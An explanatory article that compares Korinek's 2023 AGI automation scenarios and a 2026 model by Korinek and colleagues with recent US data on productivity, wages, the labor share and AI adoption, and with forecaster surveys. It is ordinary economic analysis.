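In 2023, Korinek advised policymakers to watch four indicators to tell which scenario they were in: how well AI performs work tasks, how much is invested in it, how widely firms use it, and how productivity and the labor market change. December 2026 is year 3 of the baseline. If the economy behaved exactly as the model does, the three scenarios would already look very different from one another.

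The figures below are new calculations that apply the year-by-year method, with 30 percent of output saved, to all three scenarios. Under business as usual, 1 percent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year.

| After three years | Business as usual | AGI in 20 years | AGI in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks taken over by machines | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| Output | +7% | +19% | +51% |
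| Wage | +7% | +2% | −64% |
| Labor share (66% at the start) | 66% | 57% | 16% |

### Performance, investment and adoption

Korinek considers benchmarks the most direct indicator, but a test score doesn't translate easily into a share of all human work. The closest figure to such a share is 14 percent, which Korinek and colleagues use as the mid-2026 starting point of their new model. It comes from a measure that scores each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly. Use that only assists a worker counts half. The average is 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others.

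The 14 percent is close to the baseline's 15 percent, but partly by luck. Machines in the baseline do the whole task, while many of the tasks counted here still need a person. The measure also leaves out tasks for which people rarely use Claude, and its data are from late 2025. Ratings of what language models could feasibly help with range from about a fifth of all tasks to about half. Of the scenarios, the twenty-year path therefore best fits AI's performance on office work. In physical work, there is little sign yet of either AGI scenario.

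Investment is harder to interpret. In 2023 Korinek reported that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, it would double 40 times in the baseline's twenty years and 10 times in the aggressive scenario's five. For machines to take over the last 39 percent of tasks in that time, each doubling would have to add about one percentage point in the baseline and four in the aggressive scenario. Figures on chips and data centers show how quickly computing power doubles, but not how much more work each doubling lets machines do. Rapid growth in computing power is therefore consistent with either AGI date, and even with business as usual if the next doublings add very little.

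Adoption is far behind both AGI scenarios. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys from late 2025, in which 18 percent of US firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. These firms use AI for only some tasks and only some of the time, so the 2026 model starts with people using AI for 10 percent of the work it can affect. That work is 14 percent of all human work, so people use AI for 1.4 percent of the total, less than half of what even business as usual implies after three years.

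AI use has grown rapidly, according to Korinek and colleagues, but spending may not have kept up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reported in September that business spending on AI was falling. Either lower prices or weaker demand could explain the fall.

### Productivity, pay and the labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose by 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.3 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The total is about 8 percent, close to the business-as-usual path and less than half of the baseline's 19 percent. Hourly pay after inflation rose by about 5 percent over the same three years. Neither productivity nor pay growth resembles the five-year path. Productivity growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.2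 percent a year, above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947.

The labor share looks more dramatic. It was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics is due to revise the figure on December 8. The Bureau's September summary, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, gave a lower figure, but the apparent increase since then isn't real. The Bureau revised its data in between, and the third quarter could be a record low only if the revised second-quarter figure was at least 53.0 percent.

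By a separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Changes in these series over time are a better guide than their levels, which can't be compared with the 66 percent in Korinek and Suh's model or the 60 percent in the 2026 paper. The Bureau's series, for example, covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP.

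Since 2023, real hourly pay has grown about 3 percent less than productivity. If consumer prices and the prices businesses charge rose equally fast, the labor share fell by between one and two percentage points. In the baseline scenario, it falls by nine. The official share was also falling long before generative AI. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, points out that it fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, an average of 0.4 points a year, or 1.2 points every three years. The recent decline is at most slightly faster than that, and the old trend alone would have produced a record low.

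The evidence on white-collar work is disputed. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market as relatively muted in the macroeconomic data so far. They also cite mixed findings on starting wages in exposed occupations from Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) and Azar and colleagues (2025). Starting wages matter because AI could affect newcomers first. A firm can reduce white-collar employment without layoffs if it stops hiring graduates, but hiring can also fall because of high interest rates or earlier overhiring. Korinek and colleagues think the muted data could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change.

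These data count against the assumption that firms use machines as soon as machines can do the work, but they don't refute the baseline. Korinek presented the curves as illustrations and gave no margin of error to test the data against. The model can also produce a slower start. If the tasks that machines can't yet do are mostly very hard, little would happen for years and much of the automation would come near the end. Today's wages don't rule out AGI by the end of 2028 either.

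### Korinek's new scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek published a model with Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory that centers on the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. The model runs only to the start of 2030, and in it AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers. People who lose those jobs have to search for new ones, so the model can produce unemployment, which the 2023 baseline could not. Korinek and his coauthors assign no probabilities to the three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme.

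Anthropic's institute published the paper, and some of its inputs come from data on how people use Claude. The company has an obvious interest in how important AI appears to be. However, the paper lists every parameter with its source, and readers can change the main ones in an online tool.

Each scenario starts with the share of tasks AI can affect and the share of that work for which people use it. In the extreme case these are 50 and 60 percent, so AI is involved in 30 percent of all human work. The other main inputs are how much more productive AI makes each task, how often AI works alone, and how many new human tasks appear for each task it automates.

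| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
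| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The average wage depends on how the gains from AI are split between workers and the owners of capital. To a first approximation, the percentage change in the wage is

m · d · a − (2/3) · (percentage change in the return to capital)

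where m is the share of tasks AI can affect, d is the share of that work done with AI, and a is the productivity gain in logarithms. The return here is before depreciation. In the substantial scenario, the first part comes to about 5.5 percent. Workers would get all of it if the return to capital stayed the same. But automation increases the demand for machines, which pushes the return up by 4.6 percent and leaves a wage gain of only 1.9 percent in the version of the model without unemployment.

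In the extreme scenario, the average doesn't show the wide gap between cognitive workers and everyone else. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Other workers become scarcer relative to output. Cheap legal advice and software don't replace electricians or nursing aides, and demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer. Laid-off office workers would hold down wages in those jobs by competing for them, but few manage to switch. In normal times, an hour of searching outside a worker's own group is as effective as 0.17 hours within it, but in the extreme scenario this falls to 0.04.

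### Why average wages do not collapse by 2030

The simplest reason is the time horizon. On the 30 percent saving path, the baseline's wage at the start of 2030 is still 1 percent above its starting level, because the collapse comes years later. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots, so their model doesn't cover the point at which machines can do the remaining work.

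Up to 2030, the "extreme" scenario is similar to the old baseline. AI automates 27 percent of human work in the extreme scenario, and machines automate 30 percent in the first six years of the baseline. By new calculations, output in year 6 of the baseline is 35 percent higher than if automation had stopped at the start. In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent above the no-AI path. The labor share falls from 66 to 46 percent in the baseline and from 60 to 45 percent in the extreme scenario. A reader who finds the 2026 extreme scenario implausible has reason for similar doubts about the twenty-year baseline, at least if firms adopt AI as quickly as the baseline assumes.

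The two differ on wages. In year 6 of the baseline, the wage is about 10 percent below what it would have been without further automation, while the average wage in the extreme scenario is almost 10 percent above what it would have been without AI. Much of the difference comes from capital, which automation increases by 8 percent in the baseline calculation but by 56 percent in the extreme scenario. With so much more capital, the return to capital rises much less, which brings the extreme scenario closer to the fixed return in Caselli and Manning's proof.

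Korinek and colleagues tested how much depends on this. They normally assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the return on capital.

| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Capital rises by 1% | By 3% | By 6% | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labor share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

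If capital is scarcer, the average wage falls almost as much as in the baseline calculation, and it falls even in absolute terms. The labor share falls substantially under every assumption.

The value of 3 is half of an estimate for the very long run, but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. Korinek and colleagues justify it by arguing that much of the new capital will be computing power, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the model doesn't yet link the return on capital to economic growth, and that adding the link could raise the return substantially. The effect could be large in the extreme scenario, where GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent a year. By the wage formula above, a higher return would reduce or eliminate the average wage gain. The 9.7 percent is therefore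 weak evidence that workers as a whole would do well.

Another test changes how quickly cognitive wages adjust. In the main version, they close half of the gap to the market-clearing wage each year. In the extreme scenario, if wages are fully flexible, cognitive pay ends up 42.2 percent below its no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages close only a tenth of the gap each year, cognitive pay is 2.8 percent above that path, but unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24 percent. The harm to these workers is large in both cases. In the 2023 baseline, wages are fully flexible and everyone has a job, so the whole loss appears in wages. A real economy on the same path might have high unemployment well before pay collapsed.

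Other omissions make the extreme scenario look milder than it might be. It leaves out the further layoffs that could follow when laid-off workers cut their spending, and the possibility that better research speeds up automation. It also assumes that displaced workers who switch occupations immediately earn the full wage of their new group, although past evidence shows that they usually take a pay cut.

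Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios comes after 2027, so today's data can't distinguish them. Later data on the labor share will also reflect a decline that was already under way. In the modest scenario, AI lowers the labor share by 0.6 points by 2030, but the earlier trend alone would lower the official US figure by that much in about a year and a half. The 2026 model assumes a constant labor share without AI, so comparing its scenarios with official figures requires first subtracting the existing decline.

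### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from March 2026, summarizes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with records of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent probability to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would run companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots would do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. They gave a 47 percent probability to moderate progress, in which AI would complete coding tasks that take a human five days.

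The survey's description of rapid AI progress comes close to Korinek's AGI. In that case, the median economist expected US growth of only 3.5 percent a year around 2050, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median was 2.5 percent. The baseline's long-run growth rate is 18 percent, so the economists and Korinek's baseline differ on much more than when AGI will arrive. The economists pointed to slow adoption, aging populations, trade wars, and limits on energy and chips. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

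They were more concerned about work. Under rapid progress, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the decline. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of US wealth by 2050. These forecasts are consistent with the baseline's shift of income from workers to owners, but the participation forecast doesn't show what would happen to wages.

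The American public expects somewhat more from AI in the near term. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with a labor share of 57.2 percent and GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AGI forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power center on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of experts, the median date for machines of roughly human-level ability is 2047, four years after the baseline's 2043, and the median for the full automation of labor is 2116. The later date matters more for wages because, in Korinek's model, wages collapse only when machines actually replace people.

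By June 2025, Korinek had shortened his baseline from twenty years to about ten. The September 2026 paper gives no date for AGI and rules out none of its three scenarios. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities improve, how fast the technology spreads and how much it raises productivity. Anthropic's economists added that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.
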